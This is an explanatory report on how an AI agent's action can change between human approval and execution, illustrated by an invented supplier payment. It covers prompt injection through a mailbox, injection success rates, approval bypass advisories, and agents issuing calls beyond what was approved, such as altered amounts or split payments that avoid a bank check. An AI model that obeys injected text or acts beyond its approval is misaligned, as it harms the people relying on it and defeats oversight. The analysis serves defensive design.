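# Changes to an AI agent's plan between human approval and execution, and how they can be bounded

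## How agents ask for approval and then act

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that generates text, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Depending on the software, an agent can search a mailbox, edit files, query a database or send money. Organisations that use agents often want a person to approve the riskier actions first. The agent proposes an action, the person approves or rejects it, and the software carries out an approved action, sometimes at once and sometimes much later. Between approval and execution, the action can change, and so can the facts the person relied on. Researchers in computer security have known about a version of this problem since the 1970s. Agents make it harder because they may read new material and choose again after the person has answered.

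### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a text, called the prompt or context, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its parameters, such as the file to open or the amount to pay. The program, not the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. Bolin reports that a single user request can set off hundreds of calls.

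Some of those calls only look things up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts them as tool invocations, along with calls that write, send or compute. This broad definition makes sense because a lookup gives the model text that its next call may depend on.

The Codex prompt opens with a system message, tool definitions and general instructions. It then lists what the agent may do without asking, any standing instructions from the developer or the user, the current folder, and the user's request. The model's reasoning, tool calls and their results are added below as the task proceeds. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so late in a long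 task the model may be working from a condensed form of what it read earlier.

Instructions and data therefore reach the model in one sequence. In Bolin's example, the contents of a project's README file sit a few items below the user's request. This arrangement is useful because an agent that pays invoices has to take the amount from the invoice, so the document must be able to influence the call. Labels mark whether each passage came from a tool or the user, but they do not ensure that the model weighs it correctly.

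Prompt injection exploits this. The term refers to text that the agent reads and the model treats as an instruction, though no authorised person gave it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox that the agent has permission to read, where a message may contain hostile instructions.

How often such text works depends on the model and the safeguards around it. In the summer of 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against current coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a success rate of zero against three of Anthropic's Claude models when a second model checked their actions, and 5.83 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's automatic review. The ranking deserves some caution because Anthropic commissioned the test, which left out the protections in both companies' browser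 extensions. The test does show that injected text could still manipulate a leading model despite automatic review.

### From proposal to execution

An approval is a person's recorded decision to let the agent carry out a proposed action. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, explains how approval works. For example, a developer can mark a tool that cancels customer orders as needing approval.

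1. The model issues a tool call to cancel a particular order.
2. The toolkit checks its rule before running the tool. It finds that the call needs approval and that nobody has decided yet, so it records a pending request and leaves the tool alone.
3. The run, meaning the whole sequence of steps on this task, pauses.
4. The application shows the request to a person. OpenAI's sample program prints one line with the agent's name, the tool and its parameters, and asks for a yes or no.
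5. The application stores the answer with the saved state of the run.
6. The run resumes from the point where it stopped, and the tool executes.

None of these steps rechecks the order before cancelling it, so a developer who wants a second check has to add one. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* stresses that a late answer continues the same run rather than starting a new request, however long the saved state has waited. If developers expect to upgrade the toolkit during the wait, OpenAI advises them to keep two versions installed side by side so that a paused run can resume under the right one.

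LangChain's agent framework, also widely used, pauses, saves and resumes in the same way but gives reviewers more choices. They can approve a call, edit its parameters, reject it with a comment or, if the tool asks a human a question, answer in the tool's place. LangChain warns that large edits may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool more than once.

LangChain also documents a subtler risk with conditions that developers set to decide which calls need review. The framework evaluates the condition again when the run resumes, and if the result has changed to "no review needed", the tool runs even if the reviewer said no. LangChain therefore requires the condition to always give the same result for the same call, so it can't depend on things like the time of day or a changing account balance.

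The person's decision at step four depends on what they are shown. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, treats the proposed action alone as too little to decide on, and recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. It also recommends logging who decided and when. Even this fuller account is still a description that the agent prepared from material it had read earlier.

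People also approve carelessly. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of single permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The gap is large, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

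According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now starts ordinary interactive sessions with a second model reviewing actions in the user's place. But AWS lists financial transactions among the operations that need stricter approval, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A more attentive reviewer can prevent careless approvals but cannot know what will change afterwards, so even a careful approval can go out of date.

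### One call, a plan, or a standing approval

Approvals differ in how much they allow an agent to do. The narrowest covers one tool call. When Claude Code asks to run a command in its manual mode, the prompt shows the command, and a plain "Yes" lets it run once. However, OpenAI notes that an agent operating a computer screen can bundle several actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking, into one call, and one approval can then cover them all.

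In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then writes a plan. Claude Code normally blocks edits to the user's code until the user approves the plan. At that point, the user also chooses whether to review each edit or leave that to the automatic reviewer. The user therefore settles a direction and a level of supervision before the agent has generated most of the tool calls that will carry out the plan.

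Users examine plans more closely than single prompts, rejecting 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of prompts. Part of that difference may come from ordinary revision, since the option for rejecting a plan, "No, keep planning", invites the user to ask for changes.

A standing approval also covers later actions of the same kind. Claude Code's prompt for running a project's tests offers "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. Claude Code saves this rule permanently for that project, but a standing permission to modify files ends with the session. In OpenAI's toolkit, the equivalent option approves the same tool for the rest of the run. These approvals differ widely in scope and duration, though they feel like the same click to the user. Among Claude Code users, 62 per cent have either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the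 mode that skips permission prompts.

AWS calls standing approvals "persistent trust grants" and accepts them for routine work. It acknowledges the drawback that people exercise judgement when they make the grant rather than when they review each action. AWS therefore recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, resource or shape of parameters, and advises against blanket grants for everything of a given type.

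### Acting on a check that has gone stale

Long before AI agents, programmers ran into time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failures, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), Bishop and Dilger gave the standard account of how this happens with files. They credit two 1970s research projects with describing the general class of flaw.

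In their basic example, a Unix program running with an administrator's rights has to save data in an ordinary user's file. Because the program could write anywhere, it first checks whether the user is allowed to write to the file named /tmp/X, and the user is. Before the program opens the file, someone deletes it and makes /tmp/X a second name for the system's password file. The program then opens /tmp/X and writes the data into the password file.

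The check was correct when the program made it, and the instruction to write to /tmp/X never changed. But by the time the program wrote, that name referred to a different file. Bishop and Dilger point out that a Unix program can avoid this by holding a direct reference to the file itself, called a file descriptor, and using it for both the check and the write. Another process then cannot substitute a different file between the two steps.

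They also set out two conditions for an attack. Some time must pass between the check and the action that depends on it, and an untrusted person must be able to change the relevant facts during that interval. If only trusted users can alter the folder, the interval remains but an attacker cannot use it. Someone can make the change by pointing the name at another object or by altering the object behind the name.

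In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) apply the idea to agents, where the interval falls between tool calls. They started with 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel and office work, and kept the 66 that involved at least two calls and were not injection attacks. Judging by hand, they found that in 56 of the 66, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. This count doesn't measure how often anyone would exploit such a change, but it suggests that agents normally look something up and then act on it. An approval step can lengthen the gap from seconds to hours, because the agent waits while a person reads the request, thinks about it and attends to other work.

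### A supplier payment

The rest of this report uses one payment at an invented company as its example. The company's accounts agent prepares payments for a manager to approve. The records and times are also invented.

At 09:50 the agent reads supplier record V-17, which holds the supplier's name and bank account. It then issues a tool call to pay 4,800 euros to V-17 for invoice INV-203, and the run pauses. At 10:00 the manager checks the payee, amount and invoice number and approves the payment. The run resumes later, and the payment executes at 10:40.

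The snapshot is the state of the world from which the agent prepared the proposal, here the company's records at 09:50. The commit is the moment the action takes lasting effect and the last point at which anyone can withhold it, here the payment at 10:40. The window is the time between the snapshot and the commit. In this case it lasted fifty minutes, ten of which passed before the manager answered.

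V-17 is a name, like /tmp/X, and what it refers to can change. The manager approved a payment to V-17 at 10:00, but the money goes to whichever bank account the payment software uses for that supplier, and a colleague may have changed the account in the record at 10:15. Someone else may have paid the invoice by hand, or the agent may have read a new email after the approval and issued a call for a different amount. The manager was careful and gave the narrowest kind of approval, for one call. Approving a plan to settle the week's invoices, or giving standing approval for payments to this supplier, would also have covered calls the manager had never seen. Even in the narrow case, it is unclear what the 10:00 approval still covers at 10:40.

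## What counts as a change after approval

Whether the manager's 10:00 approval still counts at 10:40 depends on what we mean by a change. The agent may have issued a different call, the same call may now send the money somewhere else, or the payment may be unchanged but the manager no longer wants it.

### A definition

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives a definition that covers all three cases. It starts from a configuration, a pair written x = (σ, c). Here σ is the state of the world, including the company's records and whether an approval is still in force. The second element, c, is the exact effect requested, meaning the full input to the operation that makes the lasting change. For the payment, c consists of the payer, the supplier, the amount and the reference text.

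An approval and the facts it depends on together form a justification, J. A policy, which someone has to write beforehand, lists what a justification must contain. Valid(x, J) means that J satisfies the policy in configuration x. Let x₀ be the configuration when the approved request was ready, and x₁ the configuration at the commit. Temporal authority divergence occurs when

Valid(x₀, J) ∧ ¬Valid(x₁, J)

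where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In words, a justification that supported the action earlier no longer supports it at the moment the action takes effect. Since a configuration has two parts, the cause can be a change in the world, a change in the request, or both at once. J is the same on both sides, so the formula concerns only whether the old approval still holds. Whether the payment is a good idea is a separate matter.

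The definition is exact only once someone has decided which facts an approval depends on. Suppose the company's policy requires a live approval and a matching amount, but nobody thought to list the supplier's bank account. A colleague edits the account at 10:15. Under the formula, nothing has diverged, because the justification still contains everything the policy requires. Santos-Grueiro accepts that a policy omitting a dependency allows effects its writers would have wanted to stop, and that one with needless requirements blocks actions nobody objects to.

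Santos-Grueiro mostly considers an agent that reads an existing approval, prepares a request and commits it later. In the payment example, however, the agent prepares the request at 09:50, and no justification exists until the manager approves it at 10:00. If the colleague had edited the account at 09:55, the approval would have rested on an outdated record from the start, so strictly speaking there would have been no valid justification to lapse. In practice, this case can be treated like a change after approval, because comparing the facts in the snapshot with the facts at the commit catches both.

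### When one approval lapses and another survives

An action can have more than one justification. Suppose the finance director had also approved the same payment by 10:00, and the manager withdraws at 10:20. The manager's justification has diverged, but the director's still stands, and software that stopped the payment would be refusing something that a person with the right to decide currently approves. If C is the set of justifications on offer, the action loses its authority altogether only when

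(some J in C has Valid(x₀, J)) ∧ (no J in C has Valid(x₁, J))

Total loss therefore always involves at least one divergence, but a single divergence may have no effect on the action. Santos-Grueiro tested such a case with LangChain's approval step and his own checking software, CommitGate. The first approver withdrew, a second approved, and the write went ahead under the second approval.

A surviving approval must meet every condition on its own. Suppose instead that the manager approved payment to the supplier's old account and never withdrew that approval, while the director approved payment to the new account and later withdrew. A program that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval naming the new account would find the first in the manager's and the second in the director's, even though nobody now approves paying the new account. Santos-Grueiro calls this pooling. He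 found it only in cases he constructed, so how often it happens in real products is unknown.

### Approvals that never covered the action

Some failures look like a change after approval but involve no change. Suppose the approval screen showed the supplier, the amount and the invoice number, but the call also ordered an express transfer at extra cost. The manager never approved that call, even if nothing changed between 10:00 and 10:40. In the formula, Valid(x₀, J) was already false.

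The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Rereading the supplier record at 10:40 doesn't help if the manager saw an incomplete request. Rereading is still needed when the request was complete, because somebody may edit the record afterwards.

Both kinds occur in deployed products. Santos-Grueiro collected security advisories, in which vendors describe a flaw and its repair, for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and for OpenClaw, another agent product. He set his selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory, or its entry in the public CVE register of software flaws, had to name a repaired version, an approval or comparable permission, and a lasting effect outside what that permission allowed. He excluded errors in parsing commands, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran with no approval at all. He also dropped four advisories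 that were open to more than one reading, which left seventeen.

In twelve of them, the product ran something other than what the person had approved, even though nothing changed between approval and execution. For example, it ran a command with arguments that the screen left out, or ran the approved command in another folder or on another machine. Six of the twelve fixes made the product show the person more or store more as part of the decision. One "always allow" approval in OpenClaw, for instance, had recorded the program but not its arguments, so it also covered the same program with different arguments.

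In the other five, an approval outlived a fact on which it depended.

| Product | What the person or operator had approved | What changed before the action ran |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Running a named script | The script's contents |
| OpenClaw | A command | The program to which the command's name led |
| OpenClaw | Work in a particular folder | The place to which the folder's link pointed |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The operator's policy, which had become stricter |
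| Cursor | A configuration entry for an outside tool server | The command inside that entry |

Four of these repeat the pattern of /tmp/X, in which a name stays the same but what it refers to changes. In the queue case, the action and its target stayed the same, and only the rule had changed. The vendors' labels support the split between the two groups, since they filed four of the five, and none of the twelve, under the standard code for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws.

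The counts don't show how common either failure is. Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw, and an advisory exists only where someone found a flaw and the vendor chose to publish it. Santos-Grueiro also sorted the advisories himself, although a language-model agent that applied his rules to all 21 candidates agreed with him on whether to include 18 of them. Still, a company that guarded only against changing facts would have missed most of the failures on this list.

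### Four variations on the payment

Suppose the agent resumes and writes "Invoice INV-203" where the approved call had "INV-203". The exact effect has changed, because the reference text is part of the input. Whether the approval still holds depends on how precisely the policy defines what the manager approved. A policy that requires identical text stops the payment, while one that requires only the same supplier, amount and invoice allows it.

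A rule that stops an action after any change will also block safe actions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, separate changes that make a pending action unsafe from changes that leave its conditions intact or have no bearing on it. In their example, an agent is about to release a dataset that has passed validation. A failed validation and a routine audit entry would each move the record from version 17 to version 18, but only the failure is a reason to stop. The researchers tested the distinction on sixteen kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with 1,600 harmless changes for each type of check. A check that stopped on any change anywhere blocked the pending action in every case. A check on the record's version number blocked it in 80 per cent of cases, and a check on the action's conditions never blocked it. These percentages largely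 reflect the mix of cases the researchers wrote, so they do not predict how often a real company would see false alarms.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports the same problem with approvals. An early version of its software compared the identifiers of authorisation records, so it refused actions after the issuing system had generated an equivalent record under a new identifier. Requiring everything to be identical is therefore too strict. But the comparison can't ignore the reference text, because if the agent had written INV-230, the supplier might have credited the money to the wrong invoice.

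In the second variation, every parameter of the request matches what the manager approved, but the colleague has changed the bank account in record V-17. If the policy lists the account, the justification fails, even if the supplier did change banks and the edit was correct, because the manager approved the payment on the old details. Divergence means that the evidence is out of date and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

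Next, the manager withdraws consent at 10:20, while the supplier, amount and account stay the same. This too is a change in the world, because the state of the world includes which approvals are in force, but software that checks only the supplier record will not detect it. Santos-Grueiro ran a test in which the approval changed while the target record, the operation and the content stayed fixed. A check on the record's version let the write through in all fifteen runs. He also cites a 2024 flaw in Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, that let it rebuild an earlier run after someone had revoked the approval of its script.

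Finally, the agent splits the payment into two transfers of 2,400 euros. Neither is the call that the manager approved, so a policy that requires the exact call blocks both. A policy based on the invoice might allow them, because the supplier still receives 4,800 euros. But if the company's bank requires a second confirmation above 3,000 euros, the single payment would have triggered that check, and the two smaller transfers don't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an action that is acceptable by itself completes a sequence that the user had forbidden, and approving one action at a time cannot reveal it.

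The first half also changes the situation in which the second half runs. Santos-Grueiro observed something similar when five models each sent two writes in one message, both approved for version 7 of a record. Nobody outside the task changed anything, but the first write moved the record to a new version, so the second write's approval no longer matched. LangChain's unmodified approval step still let the second write run.

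### Call, effect or intent

The formula does not determine what the manager's approval applies to. People who build and study agents have given three answers, which lead to different conclusions about most of the variations.

| Variation | Approval of the call | Approval of the effect | Approval of what the manager intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text reworded | Lapses | Stands if the supplier can still match the payment | Stands if the supplier can still match the payment |
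| Bank account changed | Stands | Lapses | Depends on why the account changed |
| Consent withdrawn | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Payment split in two | Lapses | Depends on whether the effect is a settled invoice or a single transfer | Depends on why the manager wanted one payment |

In approval software, a person usually approves a specific call or something broader, such as the use of a tool. The argument for approving specific calls is that the call is what the person saw and judged, and that a program can compare two calls exactly without understanding either. Exact comparison is a considerable advantage because it keeps the model's judgement out of the check.

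The edited bank account is the best argument against it, since an exact match on "V-17" doesn't catch the edit. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* makes the point generally, with cases such as an alias that expands differently or a query that the software evaluates again. Some designs that start from the call also check some of the state outside it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) ties a user's confirmation to the exact proposal and to a revision number covering the state on which permission depends, and lets the confirmation be used only once. *AID-Guard* (2026), as Santos-Grueiro describes it, has the service that carries out the action enforce the approved version of the resource or an equivalent condition. Such conditions would catch the edited bank account, but if the version covered the whole supplier record, a new telephone number would also stop the payment. When Santos-Grueiro's policy tied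 approvals to whole records, a change to a field that the models had not read led to three or four refusals for each model.

In the second answer, the approval applies to the request's effect. This assumes that the manager cares where the money ends up rather than how the request is worded, and that software can work out the result before it is too late to stop it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) likewise distinguishes the operation an agent may attempt from its effects.

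The difficulty is deciding where an effect ends. The payment moves 4,800 euros, but it also marks an invoice as settled, leaves less in the account for Friday's wages and may prompt the supplier to ship more goods. Somebody has to choose which of these effects the approval covers, and any effect left out goes unchecked. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the best-performing check let through no unsafe writes under the conditions they had declared, but it missed all five extra hazards they had placed outside those conditions.

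Under the broadest definition, a change is any departure from what the person meant, not only from the approved call or its effect. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, define the gap as the divergence between what a person intends to authorise and what the agent finally does. Their premise is that people delegate in ordinary language and leave exceptions and stopping points unsaid, so the words of an approval only partly show its limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) cites a precedent in law, the American Law Institute's definition of an agent as someone who acts on another person's behalf and subject to that person's control.

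Wu and colleagues trace the gap to three sources: the instruction was incomplete, material the agent read gained undue authority, or individually acceptable steps added up to something nobody had authorised. In their example, Alice asks for an economy flight under 250 dollars. One agent picks a morning flight, another selects a ticket at 235 dollars, and a booking service adds 28 dollars in taxes and fees without checking her limit. Alice pays 263 dollars, although each step seemed acceptable on its own.

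This gap covers much more than changes after approval. It also includes instructions that were vague from the outset and approval screens that hid part of the request. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* distinguishes authority that was checked when granted but not when used from valid instructions that software carried out correctly but against the person's wishes. An accounts department can address the first problem with another check at 10:40, but the second calls for clearer instructions.

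The main objection to intent is that no program can check it. Wu and colleagues describe it as "not directly observable by the agent", which has to work from its own interpretation. A final check against intent would therefore compare the payment with a guess about what the manager intended, and whatever had misled the agent could distort that guess too. *PAuth* tries to make intent enforceable. A task in plain language authorises only the operations needed to carry it out faithfully, and the system derives from the task a specification of the calls each service should expect. The service can check calls against that specification, but the specification is still an interpretation of what the person wrote.

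In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) prefer to base a mandate on explicit instructions, company policy and approved exceptions rather than hidden intent. All three work for Bluebear Security, which sells protection for coding agents. They say a person should review any action that this evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and that an inferred intention should not automatically become permission. Wu and colleagues respond to a similar worry by saying that their approach doesn't need perfect knowledge of what someone meant, only enough evidence to decide whether to proceed, pause or ask, and the discipline not to settle doubts in favour of acting.

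In practice the two positions are close, because under both, doubt about what someone wanted is a reason to stop. The manager plainly meant to pay the real supplier, so after the unexplained change of bank account at 10:15, the agent should hold the payment rather than assume the manager would have agreed to send it to the new account.

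## How injected text, new retrieved material and renewed reasoning alter the action

A colleague can edit the bank account in record V-17 without the agent doing anything. Injected text, newly retrieved material and renewed reasoning can alter the action only if the model has another turn (one pass through the agent loop) between the manager's approval at 10:00 and the commit. If the model uses that turn to rewrite the payment or to choose the next step of an approved plan, anything in the context can affect the result.

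According to *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), the agent in these turns forms a belief about the world from its context, and an intention from that belief. A permission then determines whether it may act. Each tool result can change the next belief and intention, but a permission, such as the manager's approval at 10:00, stays as it was granted.

An agent often takes further turns after approval for ordinary reasons. An application may record only that the manager approved "the payment to V-17" and ask the model to write the call again. When the manager approves a plan, the model still has to write most of the calls afterward. If a call fails, for example because the payment service times out at 10:40, the error message goes into the context and the model may write a second call that nobody has seen.

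### Injected text

Suppose the manager approved a plan to settle the week's undisputed invoices, starting with INV-203. At 10:20 the agent opens the accounts mailbox to find the other invoices and reads a message from an outsider containing text aimed at the model. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions an agent must meet for its actions to reflect what the user asked for. Three of them help distinguish the ways this message could alter the plan.

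Instruction integrity requires every action to trace to an authenticated user or to material the user told the agent to follow. An agent violates it by adding an extra payment to the plan because an injected message requested one.

Data flow integrity requires the values in a tool call to come from permitted sources and go to permitted destinations. Qu and colleagues mostly discuss leaks, such as passwords that end up in an outgoing email, but the condition also rules out paying the right invoice with an account number taken from the message instead of the supplier record. The agent is then still following the manager's instruction, and only a parameter has changed.

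Judgment integrity concerns the decisions an agent reaches. Let q be the user's request, d the outside material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be added text that would make no difference to a correct reasoner. For every such δ, Qu and colleagues require

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the text added. Suppose the message praises a supplier's reliability but gives no new facts about its disputed invoice. If the agent now treats the invoice as undisputed and pays it, the praise has changed a decision on which it had no bearing. Nobody issued a false instruction, and every parameter came from the company's own records.

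Altered judgment is the hardest of these to detect. A program can check an extra payment against the approved plan and an account number against the supplier record. But a payment that results from altered judgment names a real supplier and a real invoice, so it looks like any other step of the plan. Qu and colleagues compared eleven defences and found none that provably protects judgment; six did not address it. They explain that software can keep untrusted text from influencing which tool an agent chooses, but the agent must read an invoice to assess it.

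The remaining condition, tool integrity, requires a tool to do only what it is described as doing. Payment software that secretly copies the company's bank details would violate this condition even if the call was exactly the one the manager approved. This can happen without the model changing its plan, so the problem is separate from the three causes discussed here.

The hostile text can also arrive before the approval. If the agent read it at 09:45, the text may not have influenced the INV-203 proposal at 10:00 but could still be in the context at 10:30, when the model writes the next payment. A correct proposal is therefore weak evidence that the later steps are safe.

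### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Each of the contest's 41 scenarios began partway through a conversation in which an agent was using tools, writing code or operating a screen for a user. The contestant controlled one passage in the last thing the agent read, such as an email or web page. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

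This is close to the position of an agent that reads a hostile message after its plan is approved, although the contest measured harmful actions in general, not departures from an approved plan. The target actions resembled the agent's existing task, as a wrong payment resembles a right one. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. A manager could therefore see a correct proposal at 10:00 and an unremarkable report at 10:40 without learning that the agent had made a different payment in between.

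The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. All 13 models failed some of the time. Dziemian and colleagues call the success rates an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in one turn, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. An outsider writing to the accounts mailbox would know much less. But a long plan gives the agent many turns in which to act on what it has read.

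Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and names unintended financial transactions as one of the harms the scenarios cover. For more recent models, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's results for agents that use a browser. VentureBeat shows how much the results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, depended on the setting.

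| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public contest | Rate per attempt | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public contest | Rate per attempt | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
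| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 3.1% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of injection through outside content | Average rate | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |

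The setting and the number of attempts matter about as much as the model. In the graphical interface, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and still 57.1 per cent with them, yet the same model resisted every attack in the coding test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the single-attempt and average rates are similar to the 5.83 per cent that Trajectory Labs found in its separate test, so the finding of a few per cent doesn't depend on one company's method. The two Opus 5 results, which come from Anthropic's report on its own model, are a large improvement, but a rate of zero over 129 scenarios doesn't rule out success by attacks that weren't tested.

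None of these figures is the chance that a given payment will go wrong, because an attacker first has to get the agent to read the injected text, and the model then needs a turn in which it can act on that text.

### New retrieved material

At 10:25 the supplier uploads a corrected version of INV-203 for 4,650 euros. The agent searches the invoice folder again before paying, finds the new version and writes a payment call for that amount, although the manager approved 4,800 euros. No attacker is involved, and the new amount may well be what the company owes.

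This case can meet every condition Qu and colleagues set. The manager's instruction led to the action, the amount came from the proper folder, and the decision changed because a relevant fact had changed. Their formula rules out only influence from text that should make no difference. An agent can therefore act with complete integrity and still do something the approval doesn't cover.

The agent should treat the corrected amount as a new proposal. LangChain similarly advises developers whose approvals and jobs run in a separate system to create a new job for a changed request, rather than let the answer that resumes the run rewrite the old job. Having the manager review the payment again takes some time, but it keeps the company from treating consent to one amount as consent to another.

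Memory can have the same effect without a search. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose a colleague tells the agent at 10:10, in a separate conversation, that the company now pays this supplier at the end of the month. If the agent rereads its notes at 10:30, it may postpone a payment that the manager wanted made today. Qu and colleagues give an example in which one user's private budget appears in a reply to another user in a later session. Similarly, one colleague's payment preferences could enter a plan that another approved.

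The same facts in a different format can lead an agent to act differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) changed date formats, parameter names and the layout of tool output without changing the meaning. Most models handled the changes well. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from the same project, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 0.919 on simulated airline customer service, meaning it succeeded about 92 per cent as often after the changes as before. The score measures only success, so it doesn't show how often the agent succeeded by a different route from the one a person might have approved.

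### Renewed reasoning

The model can also write a different call from the same context. It generates text in small pieces called tokens. For each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a less likely token. At ordinary settings, two requests to draft the INV-203 payment may produce calls with differently worded references.

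Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most likely token every time, but it doesn't guarantee the same call each time. Computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. Rabanser and colleagues note that this order can vary with how the hardware schedules the work and how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

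Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, add that small differences in what tools return can send an agent down a different path even at temperature zero. They measure this by starting two runs from the same state s and comparing their actions step by step:

U(s, s) = E[ Σ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the actions of the two runs at step t. The distance d is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The factor γ (gamma), a number below one, gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over many pairs of runs. A score of zero means the agent always takes equivalent actions from that point on. Two payments to V-17 with differently worded references would ideally count as equivalent, while payments of 4,800 and 4,650 euros would count as contradictory.

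Qu and colleagues' formula for judgment integrity treats J(q, d) as a single decision. But if the model can reach different decisions from the same request and material, J may vary even when no text has been added. A company that sees a different payment at 10:40 therefore can't conclude from the difference alone that someone manipulated the agent.

Training can reduce the variation. When Abichandani and colleagues rewarded models for consistency, run-to-run variation in task progress fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and task set. The largest reductions were 30.9 per cent on one set of tasks and 50.5 per cent on another, but some variation remained.

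The action may also change during a long wait. If the program condenses a long context, as Codex does, the shorter version might keep the supplier and the amount but drop the manager's comment that the money should come from the euro account. The provider may also update the model while the run is paused, and a better model may not be more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to do the same task.

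### Steps that run again on resumption

Sometimes the model runs again because of how the software resumes after a pause. LangGraph, LangChain's software for building agents, divides a workflow into pieces of code called nodes. A node can call a function named interrupt to pause the run for a person's answer. According to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning when the run resumes, so all the code before the interrupt runs again, including any call to the model.

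Suppose a developer puts the drafting of the payment and the request for approval in one node.

1. At 09:50 the node asks the model for a draft, and the model proposes 4,800 euros to V-17.
2. The node calls interrupt, and the application shows the draft to the manager.
3. At 10:00 the manager says yes.
4. The run resumes later, LangGraph restarts the node, and the model writes a new draft.
5. The node reaches the interrupt again. This time LangGraph returns the manager's yes immediately.
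6. The node pays the new draft.

The two drafts may be identical, but this design doesn't ensure it. LangGraph matches answers to interrupts by their order within the node and doesn't check what the person saw. The manager's yes would therefore release the payment whether it was for 4,650 euros or 4,800.

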